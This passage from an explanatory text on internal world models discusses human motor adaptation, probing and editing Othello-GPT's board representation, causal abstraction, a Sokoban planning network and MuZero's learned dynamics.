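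More recent work suggests that "implicit adaptation" covers at least two processes. In *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) delayed the cursor by 1.5 seconds, which almost eliminates learning from sensory prediction errors, and rotated it so gradually that people found it hard to tell how much of the error was their own. When told to reach straight for the target, people still veered off by 10 to 14 degrees. The effect was smaller in people warned about the rotation and larger in people told that repeated movements make the hand drift. Wang and colleagues call this process implicit aiming, and argue that it depends on whether people blame an error on themselves or on the equipment.

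This complicates the results from mirrors. An experiment that measures implicit adaptation by asking people to drop their strategies may be measuring implicit aiming together with the older, more automatic process. One of these could use a forward model even if the other does not.

The equations at the start of this section are also too simple for either hypothesis, because they make learning proportional to the error and stop it when the error reaches zero. According to *Perceptual error based on Bayesian cue combination drives implicit motor adaptation*, implicit adaptation sometimes overcompensates, and it levels off over a wide range of larger errors. Wilterson and Taylor (2021) found in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* that even five days of practice did not remove this limit. Such a limit would explain why people's errors in a mirror don't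 grow forever, but it could be in either a forward model or a policy.

### Feldman's objection

The physiologist Anatol Feldman rejects the assumption, shared by both hypotheses, that the brain works out commands that move the arm. In his theory, the brain sets a reference position, and the muscles become active according to how far the arm is from it. To move the hand, the brain shifts this position, and the muscles and reflexes then pull the arm towards it, much as a heater warms a room after somebody turns up the thermostat.

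Suppose the hand rests at 0 and the brain shifts the reference to 20 centimetres. The muscles pull until the hand arrives. If a weight holds the hand back at 17, they keep pulling with a force that depends on the remaining 3 centimetres. The brain hasn't calculated any forces or predicted where the hand will go.

Feldman supports this with a problem about posture. Reflexes resist any push that moves a resting arm. If the brain moved the arm only by sending the muscles a burst of activity, the same reflexes should pull it back to where it started. They don't, so Feldman infers that the brain has changed the position to which the reflexes return the arm.

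He also argues that the brain can't work out where the arm is from a copy of the command alone, because the same reference position goes with many actual positions, depending on the load. In the example, the brain could work out the hand's position by taking the reference, 20, and subtracting the 3 centimetres that the muscles signal. This calculation uses a signal from inside the brain, but it measures the hand's position rather than predicting it.

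Feldman's theory can accommodate force-field learning. People could learn to shift the reference along a path that counteracts the robot, and when the robot stopped pushing, the altered path would produce an after-effect. Miall and colleagues' results are harder for the theory to explain. If the brain only had to set the reference at the target, an outdated estimate of the hand's starting point should not matter. Feldman could reply that the brain also plans the path of the reference, and that the pulses disturb this plan. But he would have to explain why the error reverses when the hand has been moving the other way, whereas this reversal follows from an outdated estimate without any further assumption.

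The objection is therefore more convincing against the claim that every reach *requires* a forward model than against the evidence that people have one. A controller can follow a shifting reference without modelling the plant.

### The five questions

The answers differ for the brain's estimate of where the hand is and for the policy that implicit adaptation adjusts.

| Question | Estimate of hand position | Adjusted policy |
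|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Yes, with small errors. People in the dark overestimated their movement by up to 0.9 centimetres on average. | The policy contains commands that suit the situation, but no state that changes as the arm moves. |
| Use | Probably. Pulses over the cerebellum made people reach as if from an earlier hand position. | Yes. The after-effects show that the changed commands control the arm. |
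| Decoupling | Untested here. The participants could not see the hand, but they could still feel it. | The changes outlast the distortion, but only as stored settings. |
| Error | Feedback can correct the estimate, as the shrinking overestimate in the dark suggests. | Misses change the policy, but in a mirror they change it in the wrong direction. |
| Source of the match | Probably learning. These experiments do not show how people acquired it. | Learning from errors, together with an assumption about which way to correct them. |

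## Othello-GPT: a board state inside a sequence predictor

Othello-GPT is a neural network that receives a list of moves from the board game Othello and predicts which moves would be legal next. It is not a controller, since it does not play to win and its predictions do not affect any board. It is included here because researchers used it to work out many of the tests for learned internal models. In studies of human reaching, researchers could disturb the brain's estimate of where the hand is, but they could not read the estimate directly or set it to a chosen value. In an artificial network, they can do both.

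### The network and its games

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then turns the trapped discs over. A disc can change colour many times, so someone with only the list of moves must work through the whole game to find out which moves are legal next.

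Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small version of GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on such lists of moves. The network turns each move into 512 numbers, which eight layers revise in turn. Each layer can also use the numbers for earlier moves. The network uses the final numbers for the latest move to compute the probability that the next move will be on each of the 60 playable squares. It was not given the rules, a picture of the board, or the fact that C4 is next to B4.

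One version of Othello-GPT learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. On games it had not seen, the random-games network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship network and 93.29 per cent for an untrained one. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game with one particular opening from the training data. The network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

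### Reading the board with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. Here it takes the 512 numbers from one layer and classifies a given square as black, white or empty. An ordinary Othello program supplies the right answers for training the probe, while the network stays unchanged. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each possible answer and chooses the answer with the highest score. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network and can compute more complicated functions.

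Li and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on every layer. The lowest error rates were:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time, because discs cover that share of the squares. A probe that found all the empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about half as often, or 23.5 per cent. The linear probes did little better than that, so they may have learned hardly anything about colour. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board, but not in a simple linear form.

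### What a probe alone cannot show

A probe that recovers the board may have computed it from the moves instead of finding it in the network. The moves determine the board, so any internal state that preserves them contains enough information to reconstruct it, and a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and apply them. The untrained network provides a check, because its random weights also preserve some information about the moves. The same nonlinear probe failed on that network, so training must have made the board easier to read.

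John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check, the control task, in 2019. Researchers give each word a random label, the same wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The network's training doesn't depend on these labels, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised which label goes with which word. If a probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 95 per cent on random labels, the first score is weak evidence that the network encodes parts of speech.

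Neither check shows whether the network uses the information. Othello-GPT could contain a perfect representation of the board that its later layers don't use. To find out, a researcher has to change that representation and see whether the predictions change with it.

Li and colleagues did this by adjusting the network's activity in small steps until the probe reported a different colour for one chosen square. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

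In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game could produce. The network averaged 0.06 errors with the edit, compared with 2.59 without it. It therefore cannot have been looking up similar games from its training.

A single edit often wasn't enough, because each layer also draws on the unedited lists for earlier moves. In one example, the next layer changed an edited disc back to its original colour, and the new colour lasted only after the researchers repeated the edit in later layers.

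### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a much simpler representation of the board in the same network. Its linear probes classified each disc as belonging to the player to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. This raised accuracy from about 75 per cent to as much as 99.6 per cent.

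It may seem odd that this makes such a difference, since anybody who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions. But a linear probe cannot make the translation. Write m = 1 for "mine" and m = −1 for "yours", and t = 1 when black is to move and t = −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and t are equal. A linear probe computes

score = a·m + b·t + c

and answers "black" if the score is positive. The two cases in which the disc is black have scores of a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. The two cases in which it is white have scores of a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c. So the first two cannot both be positive while the last two are both negative.

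A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, so the one in the 2022 experiments probably itself computed which colour "mine" referred to. It still depended on the network for the rest of the board.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the board more simply, by adding a list of numbers to the network's activity in each layer. Using one list to turn an opponent's disc into "mine" left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Using another to erase a disc left an average of 0.02. Each list was the same in every game, so the editing method could not itself have computed the consequences for each position.

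### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity in a language network represents some property of its input:

1. Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

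Harding drew these conditions from widely supported philosophical accounts and offered them as building blocks of a theory rather than a complete definition. Harding included the third condition because people often want to explain a network's mistakes. Suppose the network BERT labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that BERT has classified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation only makes sense if BERT's internal activity can misrepresent a word.

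The probes provide evidence that Othello-GPT contains information about the board, and the edits provide evidence that it uses this information. The edits also show how the internal board could be wrong, since after an edit the network's predictions fit a board that differs from the one in the game. Harding suggests testing for misrepresentation with an intervention called "correct". When Othello-GPT makes an ordinary mistake, one could check whether the internal board had a disc of the wrong colour, and whether correcting it made the prediction legal.

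*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation need not include the third condition, the possibility of error, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. A wrong disc does lead to an illegal prediction only because of what later layers do with it, but that seems a reason to combine the third condition with the second rather than drop it.

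It is also unclear what it means for Othello-GPT's internal state to be wrong about the board. If any decoding method is allowed, a state that preserves the moves can always yield the right board, so it is never wrong. *Use and usability* (2026) proposes counting only information that a linear decoder can read. Even the best linear decoder will make some mistakes, and we can treat these as misrepresentations.

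### A definition on a two-square board

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give an exact definition of a world model. Write w for a state of the world and α(w) for the input that the network receives from it. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into an internal state, and the second part, f₂, turns that state into the output. The internal state contains a world model if there are simple functions g and φ such that, for every w,

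g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The function φ simplifies the world, for example by reducing a game of Othello to the colours on the board. The function g reads the same simplified state from the network. Researchers must decide in advance which functions count as simple, and for g they usually choose linear ones. Without this limit, g could compute the whole model by itself.

In a simple example, a board has two squares, left and right. Each holds a disc that is white on one side and black on the other, and both discs start white side up. On each turn, a player turns over the left disc (L), the right disc (R) or both (B). After two moves, the game ends if the discs match and continues otherwise. A network receives the two moves and predicts whether the game will continue.

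| Moves | Left disc | Right disc | Does the game continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL, RR or BB | white | white | no |
| LR or RL | black | black | no |
| LB or BL | white | black | yes |
| RB or BR | black | white | yes |

Suppose the network has one internal unit for each disc, and that unit is 1 when the disc is black and 0 when it is white. Then φ gives the colours on the board, g reads the two units, and the equation holds in every row.

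That is not enough for an interesting model, because the board might already be obvious from the input or the output. So Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add three conditions.

The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it from the input. A linear function of the moves would add a score for the first move to a score for the second, and classify the left disc as black if the total was positive. The totals for LR and RL would have to be positive, and those for LL and RR negative. But LR and RL together contain the same four scores as LL and RR together, so the two pairs must have equal combined totals, and no linear function of the moves can do what the network has done.

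The internal model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output. For example, "the game ends" is the right output whether the board holds two white discs or two black ones, so the output doesn't determine the board.

The model is *causal* if the output, or some chosen aspect of it, depends on the internal state through the model. In this network, the answer is "continue" exactly when the two units differ. If a researcher changes the left unit from 0 to 1, the answer changes as it would if somebody turned over the left disc. Here the model determines the whole output, so it is also *causally complete*.

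A different network could make the same predictions with just one unit, which tracks whether the players have turned over an odd number of discs in total. After LR the total is two and the game ends, while after LB it is three and the game continues. This unit does not reveal the colour of the left disc. It does show whether the discs differ, but so does the output. The one-unit network therefore has no emergent model, even though its predictions are perfect.

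This supports Li, Viégas and Wattenberg in defining a world model by what is inside the network rather than by how well it performs. They point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table, and that it seems unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game.

Othello-GPT appears to satisfy all three conditions. The board is not in general a linear function of the list of moves, different boards can have the same legal moves, and editing the internal board changes the predictions. The internal board matches the real one only approximately, which the definition allows. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that an approximate world model may explain only part of a network's behaviour. The rest may depend on miscellaneous rules of thumb.

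The definition is weaker than it may sound, because it also covers some detectors. One of its examples is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single unit registered whether the review was positive or negative, and fixing its value changed the tone of the network's text. Under the definition, that unit is a causal world model of the reviewer's feelings. On Ramsey's account, however, it looks more like one of the rods on the toy car, because the text sets it and it passes on the effect. Othello-GPT's representation of the colours of many discs in a fixed arrangement comes closer to the groove.

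### The board and the rules that change it

The condition that the traffic-light counter met covers how one state leads to the next, but the 2025 definition does not. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave the effects of actions to later work. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) also requires the internal state to change in approximately the same way as the process that generated the data.

The board code in Othello-GPT changes correctly from move to move, but the network must work out much of the board afresh each time from the list of moves. As Nanda and colleagues explain, updating the previous board with each new move throughout a game would take about 60 layers, one for each move, and the network has eight. The experiments edited the board only at the latest move, so they don't show whether an edit would carry over to the next one. If it didn't, the network would have an internal board but no internal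 rule for updating it.

In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued in an online post that Othello-GPT had learned "a bag of heuristics" for working out the board, meaning many separate rules that each cover a small part of it. One rule might be that B4 changes colour if somebody has just played on A4 while B4 and C4 hold particular discs. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Lin and colleagues found a neuron that activates after such a move and updates the internal board.

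A person who knows Othello applies one rule in every direction and on every square. If the network has separate rules for separate squares, it resembles Grush's lookup table more than his articulated emulator. Such local rules are evidence against a single general procedure for computing the board, but not against the board itself, because they can still produce a correct board that later layers use. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which describes individual neurons by fitting decision trees to them, still accepts a two-step account in which the network updates its board, then uses it to predict legal moves.

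The two-step account fits the end of the game less well. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, even when only 90 per cent of the board had to be right. Late in the game, few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal, so simple rules may be enough. Yet editing the board at this stage still worked, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network probably combines the internal board with rules that bypass it.

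Cao and colleagues tested whether the network's activity also reflects the rules. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves, and could distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that trapped nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. They then tried to detect illegal moves without training a probe on them. They measured how much the 512 numbers changed from one turn to the next, and found that this change tended to shrink after an illegal move. A score based on this shrinkage ranked a randomly chosen illegal move above a randomly chosen legal one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

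These results show that an illegal move leaves a trace in the network. Cao and colleagues leave to future work whether the trace affects the network's predictions, so for now the finding has the same limitation as any probe result without an intervention.

### Vafa's tests

Keyon Vafa and colleagues test for world models through behaviour instead. In the two-square game, LL and BB lead to the same board, so whatever can follow one can follow the other. A network with a coherent model should allow the same moves after both. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) applied this idea to transformers, the family of networks that includes GPT. One had learned from taxi routes in New York, and its predictions implied an incoherent street map, with streets that do not exist.

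According to Cao and colleagues, the championship version of Othello-GPT also did badly. It could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal moves, most of the games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems.

Near-perfect predictions and a near-perfect probe may in general be compatible with memorised statistics, as Cao and colleagues conclude, but the championship network is not a good example. In the 2022 experiments, 5 per cent of its top predictions were illegal and the best probe misread 9 per cent of squares. It seems to have represented the board less accurately to begin with, perhaps because expert games cover only a small part of the possible positions. This difference is a good reason to ask about a particular trained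 network rather than about Othello-GPT in general.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, set a harder test, which they call an inductive bias probe. It asks what a network finds easy to learn next. If a network has a model of the board, it should readily learn new facts that depend on the board. The experimenters assign an answer of 0 or 1 at random to each state of the world, retrain the network on a few examples, and record its answers to new ones. They repeat this with many random assignments and measure two things:

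- Respecting state: how often the network gives the same answer to two inputs that lead to the same state.
- Distinguishing state: how often it gives different answers to two inputs that lead to different states.

Suppose someone retrains only the last step of the two small networks, so that each must base its answers on its existing units. Both can give the same answer after LL and BB. But only the network with a unit for each disc can separate two white discs from two black ones, because the one-unit network's unit has the same value for both.

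Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. The networks they tested tended to learn functions of the set of legal next moves rather than of the whole board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this bias to training. The part of the training signal that comes directly from predicting the next move favours features that help with that prediction, so it doesn't require the network to distinguish two boards with the same legal moves. The paper argues that other pressures lead the network to keep a representation of the whole board, such as the advantage of computing something now that later predictions will need.

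In a better-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately even in systems it had not seen. They then retrained it on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them did not resemble Newton's law. The formula also differed between sets of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned a collection of special-purpose rules instead of one model.

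The network may still have had a model of motion other than Newton's. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits without a concept of gravitational force. A device that used his ellipses could keep step with a planet, just as the sealed counter keeps step with the light without reproducing the wiring that changes it. So the missing forces show only that the network lacked Newton's model. The varying laws are stronger evidence against a model, because a network with any single account of motion that determined the forces should have given consistent ones. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which takes up the same problem, notes that forces failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and describes the reason as unclear.

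Another reply is that the board edits test whether the internal board affects the predictions the network already makes, while the inductive bias probe tests whether retraining uses that board for something new. A network could pass the first test and fail the second if features closer to its usual output were easier to adapt. Vafa and colleagues note that several different descriptions of the world may be readable from one network, and that an ordinary probe can't show which one the network uses. Their test is therefore good evidence about how far a model will transfer, but weaker evidence about whether the network contains one.

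### Matching any network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction, which is older and more general than the board edits, also relies on changing a network's internal state. Researchers start with an algorithm that might describe what the network does, such as "find the colour of each disc, then compare them". An alignment map translates the network's internal state into the algorithm's variables and back. If changing a variable in the network always has the same effect as changing it in the algorithm, researchers conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

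Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this conclusion is empty if the alignment map can be as complicated as one likes. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and lists of moves are.
2. Every layer preserves all the information in the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that would produce it.
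4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Given these assumptions, an alignment map exists between the network and any algorithm for the task. On the two-square board, for example, the second assumption means that a complicated map can recover the two moves from the internal state and work out the colours of the discs. If the experimenter wants to turn over the left disc, the map calculates what the output should then be and selects an internal state that produces it, which exists by the third assumption. The edit succeeds, but the rules of the game are in the map, and the network's own connections may have nothing to do with discs.

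Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice too. They tested language networks from the Pythia collection on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a complicated map, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to untrained networks with random settings, and to small trained networks that could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained network.

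This resembles Newman's problem and has a similar remedy, which is to restrict the relations that count. Allowing only linear maps makes the evidence from Othello-GPT fairly safe, because Nanda and colleagues changed discs by adding fixed lists of numbers, and such additions are too simple to contain the rules of Othello. The original 2022 edits relied on a nonlinear probe, so they would be easier to doubt on their own, although the same probe failed on an untrained network.

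Sutter and colleagues also note that their theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. They describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting. But the maps in their experiments did work on held-out test examples, so checking a few new cases doesn't remove the problem.

Networks may also store some concepts nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they do. If researchers had used only linear probes for black and white, they would have concluded that Othello-GPT did not represent the board. A failed linear probe is therefore only weak evidence that a network lacks a model, even though a successful linear edit is strong evidence that it has one.

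### The five questions

1. Correspondence: yes, in the network trained on random games. The best linear probe reads 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, though accuracy falls towards the end of the game. The championship network's board is less accurate.
2. Use: yes. Changing the internal board changes the predicted moves in the way the rules require. Late in the game, the network probably uses simpler rules as well.
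3. Decoupling: yes, in one sense. The network receives moves but never the board, so its board code depends on the moves alone, like an emulator that receives efference copies but no sensory signals. It does need the list of moves, and it may be unable to update an internal board without it.
4. Error: later layers can reverse an edit that conflicts with the earlier moves, and an illegal move leaves a detectable trace. No experiment described here shows that the network uses the trace to correct anything.
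5. Source of the match: training produced the board code, and the edits show that the network itself relies on it. The reader supplies the names. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which credits Othello-GPT with a hidden model of the game, includes among its assumptions a convention that pairs each move symbol with a square.

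## Two game-playing agents: a Sokoban network and MuZero

Unlike Othello-GPT, the two networks in this section choose moves, so they are controllers, and the games they play are their plants. Both learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. Researchers call MuZero model-based because its designers gave it a component for predicting the results of its moves, and they call the Sokoban network model-free because it was given no such component. But these labels describe only what the designers put in, and training may have added a model to the Sokoban network or left MuZero with a poor one.

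### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used levels with four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 grid.

Arthur Guez and colleagues designed the network, called DRC, in 2019. It has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The network updates a square's numbers from those of the square and its immediate neighbours, using the same connection weights everywhere on the board. It runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. It keeps its numbers from one move to the next.

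DRC behaves as if it plans. It plays Sokoban at least as well as MuZero, and it solves more levels when it gets extra ticks before its first move. But extra time could help for other reasons, so Bush and colleagues looked for a plan inside the network.

### Reading the plan

They trained linear probes to read two facts about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and in which direction
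- whether the agent will push a box off the square again, and in which direction

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Most squares are "never", so a probe could be very accurate by always predicting "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. For each value, it combines the share of that value's squares that the probe correctly identifies with the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are right.

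Averaged over the five values, the best probe that used only the 32 numbers for a single square scored 0.93 for box pushes and 0.86 for steps. A probe given only that square's contents scored about 0.25 and 0.23. Adding the contents of the eight surrounding squares raised the score for box pushes to only 0.52. The network had therefore computed much more about its future moves than a simple probe could read from the board.

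Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over those ticks. The routes the probes read often grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until the two ends met.

One set of levels tested whether the agent used the extra time to extend these routes. Each level had a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another box beside a target at the entrance. Pushing the nearer box onto its target would block the corridor. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra steps to solve at least half the levels. This is consistent with the agent extending its route back from the far end by a few squares at each step.

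### Editing the plan

To test whether the agent used the plan, Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which it could walk either a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activations at the squares on the short route, and the probe's weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the first square of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also made edits with weights from randomly initialised probes.

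| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits often worked too, presumably because any disturbance can make the agent leave its usual route. The trained edits worked much more often, especially in the third layer. In other levels, which the agent could otherwise solve only with extra time, editing the plan let it succeed without that time.

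These results show that the plan guides the agent's moves. Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edits at every step, so the results don't show whether the network would keep an edited plan by itself.

### How the plan grows and shrinks

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the connections that build the plan in another DRC network, trained on 10-by-10 boards. They could read its plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each with one number for every square. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Other channels do the same for left, up or down, or for the agent's own steps.

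The researchers classified 59 channels as part of the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored since the previous move reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

Suppose a row has five squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. The box must go right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The network first activates the "right" channel at square 1, because a box is there, and at square 4, because a push from there would reach the target. One set of connections then copies this activity forwards from square 1 to square 2, and another copies it backwards from square 4 to square 3, which completes the route.

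If there is a wall on square 3, the network gives that square negative numbers, and the same connections carry these back to square 2 and then square 1, until the route disappears. Weaker connections between channels for different directions let a new route turn and go round the wall. If two good routes start from the same square, their channels inhibit each other until only the stronger route is active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for this inhibition, both routes remained active.

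Multiplying the strength of the route-extending connections by 1.4 enabled the network to solve a level on a 40-by-40 board, because the stronger connections could hold longer routes together.

### Is it a plan or a model?

A plan specifies what the agent will do, whereas a model specifies what would happen if the agent took various actions, including ones it will never take. A delivery driver's list of turns is a plan, and a street map is a model. The toy car's groove could serve as both because there was only one way round its course.

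The probes and edits show that DRC contains a plan. Both facts the probes decode are about the agent's future behaviour, so Bush and colleagues could label the squares correctly only after watching the agent finish the level. But a network could store and follow a list of pushes without representing why those pushes work.

Bush and colleagues argue that the network also has an implicit model, because it revises its plans in ways that depend on their consequences. If it has routed two boxes to the same target, it reroutes one of them. If the experimenters add a wall across a planned route, it finds another route, and if they remove a wall, it sometimes finds a shorter one. It even plans routes from boxes to targets on boards with no agent to push them, though it sometimes loses these plans later. These examples come from hand-designed levels, so they show what the network can do rather than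 how reliably it does it.

The connections are better evidence than the plan because they stay the same from level to level and match what a push does. A push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the forward connections in the "right" channels carry activity one square to the right. This satisfies the structure-preserving condition, with pushes in place of the motor commands that Grush's emulator receives. When a wall blocks the box, the negative number stops the activity from spreading. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found some components of a transition model, a model of how one state leads to the next.

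The phrase "some components" seems accurate. Before pushing a box right, the agent has to reach the square to the left of the box, and an earlier push may have blocked the way. Spreading activity along a row doesn't take this into account. The network sometimes drops routes for this reason, so it must detect the problem somehow, but the connections described here don't form a component that takes any board and any move and gives the next board. Guez and colleagues' design also contributed to the match, since it forces the network to apply the same rule to every square. Othello-GPT had no such constraint and may have learned separate rules for different parts of the board.

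Two experiments could distinguish a plan from a model more clearly. First, researchers could probe for the results of pushes the agent isn't going to make, then move the targets but not the walls. The plan should change, while any information about what each push would do should stay the same. Second, researchers could alter the connections so that activity in the "right" channels spreads diagonally. If the network uses these connections as a model, it should get worse at ordinary Sokoban but better at a version in which boxes pushed to the right slide diagonally. This second experiment is the same test as fitting the toy car with a mirror-image groove and then mirroring the course.

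A broad enough definition of a world model would make these experiments unnecessary. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model as any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. DRC clearly meets this definition, but so would a network that had learned only to detect walls.

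### MuZero's three functions

Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced MuZero in 2019. It plays Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi at a superhuman level, and also plays Atari video games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, used the real rules of the game to work out where its moves would lead, but MuZero learns a substitute for those rules.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its three learned functions:

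1. The representation function, *encode*, turns the current position into an internal state.
2. The dynamics function, *step*, takes an internal state and a move, and gives the next internal state and the reward for the move.
3. The prediction function, *predict*, takes an internal state and gives a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each possible move, and the value is the total future reward that MuZero can expect, with later rewards usually counting for less.

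To choose a move, MuZero encodes the current position once. It then uses the dynamics function to try out many sequences of moves, following up those that have gone well so far or that the policy favours. It receives nothing from the game during this search, so this is off-line use in Grush's sense. After making its move, it encodes the new position and starts again. Unlike the chess player's second board, MuZero's internal board includes its own rules for what each move does.

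In training, MuZero replays sequences of moves from its own games and compares the model's predictions of reward, value and policy with targets at each step. It then adjusts all three functions to reduce the errors. The policy target is how often the search tried each move, and the value target combines rewards from the game with a later estimate from the search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that there is no target for the next internal state. MuZero therefore doesn't have to be able to reconstruct the board or the screen.

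It doesn't have to satisfy the structure-preserving condition either. For a position s and a move a, the condition would be

step(encode(s), a) = encode(next(s, a))

so that imagining a move and actually making it would lead to the same internal state. MuZero's training favours only a weaker match:

predict(step(encode(s), a)) = predict(encode(next(s, a)))

The two internal states can differ as long as they lead to the same predictions.

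### Value equivalence

Suppose a player in a hall can go left or right. The right door leads to an empty cellar, where the game ends. The left door leads to a kitchen, where the player can take a coin for 1 point or wait and get nothing. Either choice ends the game. A second game is identical except that the left door leads to a garden with a coin in it.

The two games look different, but any given policy earns the same score in both. Going left and taking the coin earns 1 point, and every other choice earns nothing. A model of the kitchen game would therefore give the right values for the garden game. If MuZero learned the kitchen game, nothing in its internal state would need to correspond to the kitchen's sink or floor tiles.

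Now change the garden so that the coin falls into the player's hand if she waits.

| Policy | Points in the kitchen game | Points in the new garden game |
|---|---|---|
| Go right | 0 | 0 |
| Go left and take the coin | 1 | 1 |
| Go left and wait | 0 | 1 |

The kitchen model is still right about the first two policies but wrong about the third, and a player who never waits will not discover the error.

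Grimm and colleagues turned this idea into a definition in 2020. For each policy, they compare what the model and the real game give for

r + γ·v(next state)

averaged over the moves the policy might make. Here r is the reward, v is a function that assigns a number to each state, and γ sets how much later rewards count. A model is value-equivalent to the game, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if these results always agree.

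According to the survey, fewer models pass as the sets grow, until only the true model is left. For example, a function that assigns 3 to the kitchen and 2 to the original garden would distinguish the first two games. But no policy earns different amounts in those two rooms, so this function isn't the value of any policy. Grimm and colleagues' later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), allows only functions that are the values of policies, and interprets MuZero's training in these terms. By that standard, a model may confuse the kitchen with the original garden even if it has to be right about every policy.

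MuZero's internal state could still be a model despite this kind of simplification. The counter beside the gate didn't need to register the traffic light's brightness, but it did need to distinguish red from amber. Similarly, it is safe to treat the kitchen like the original garden but not like the new one.

### How accurate MuZero's model is

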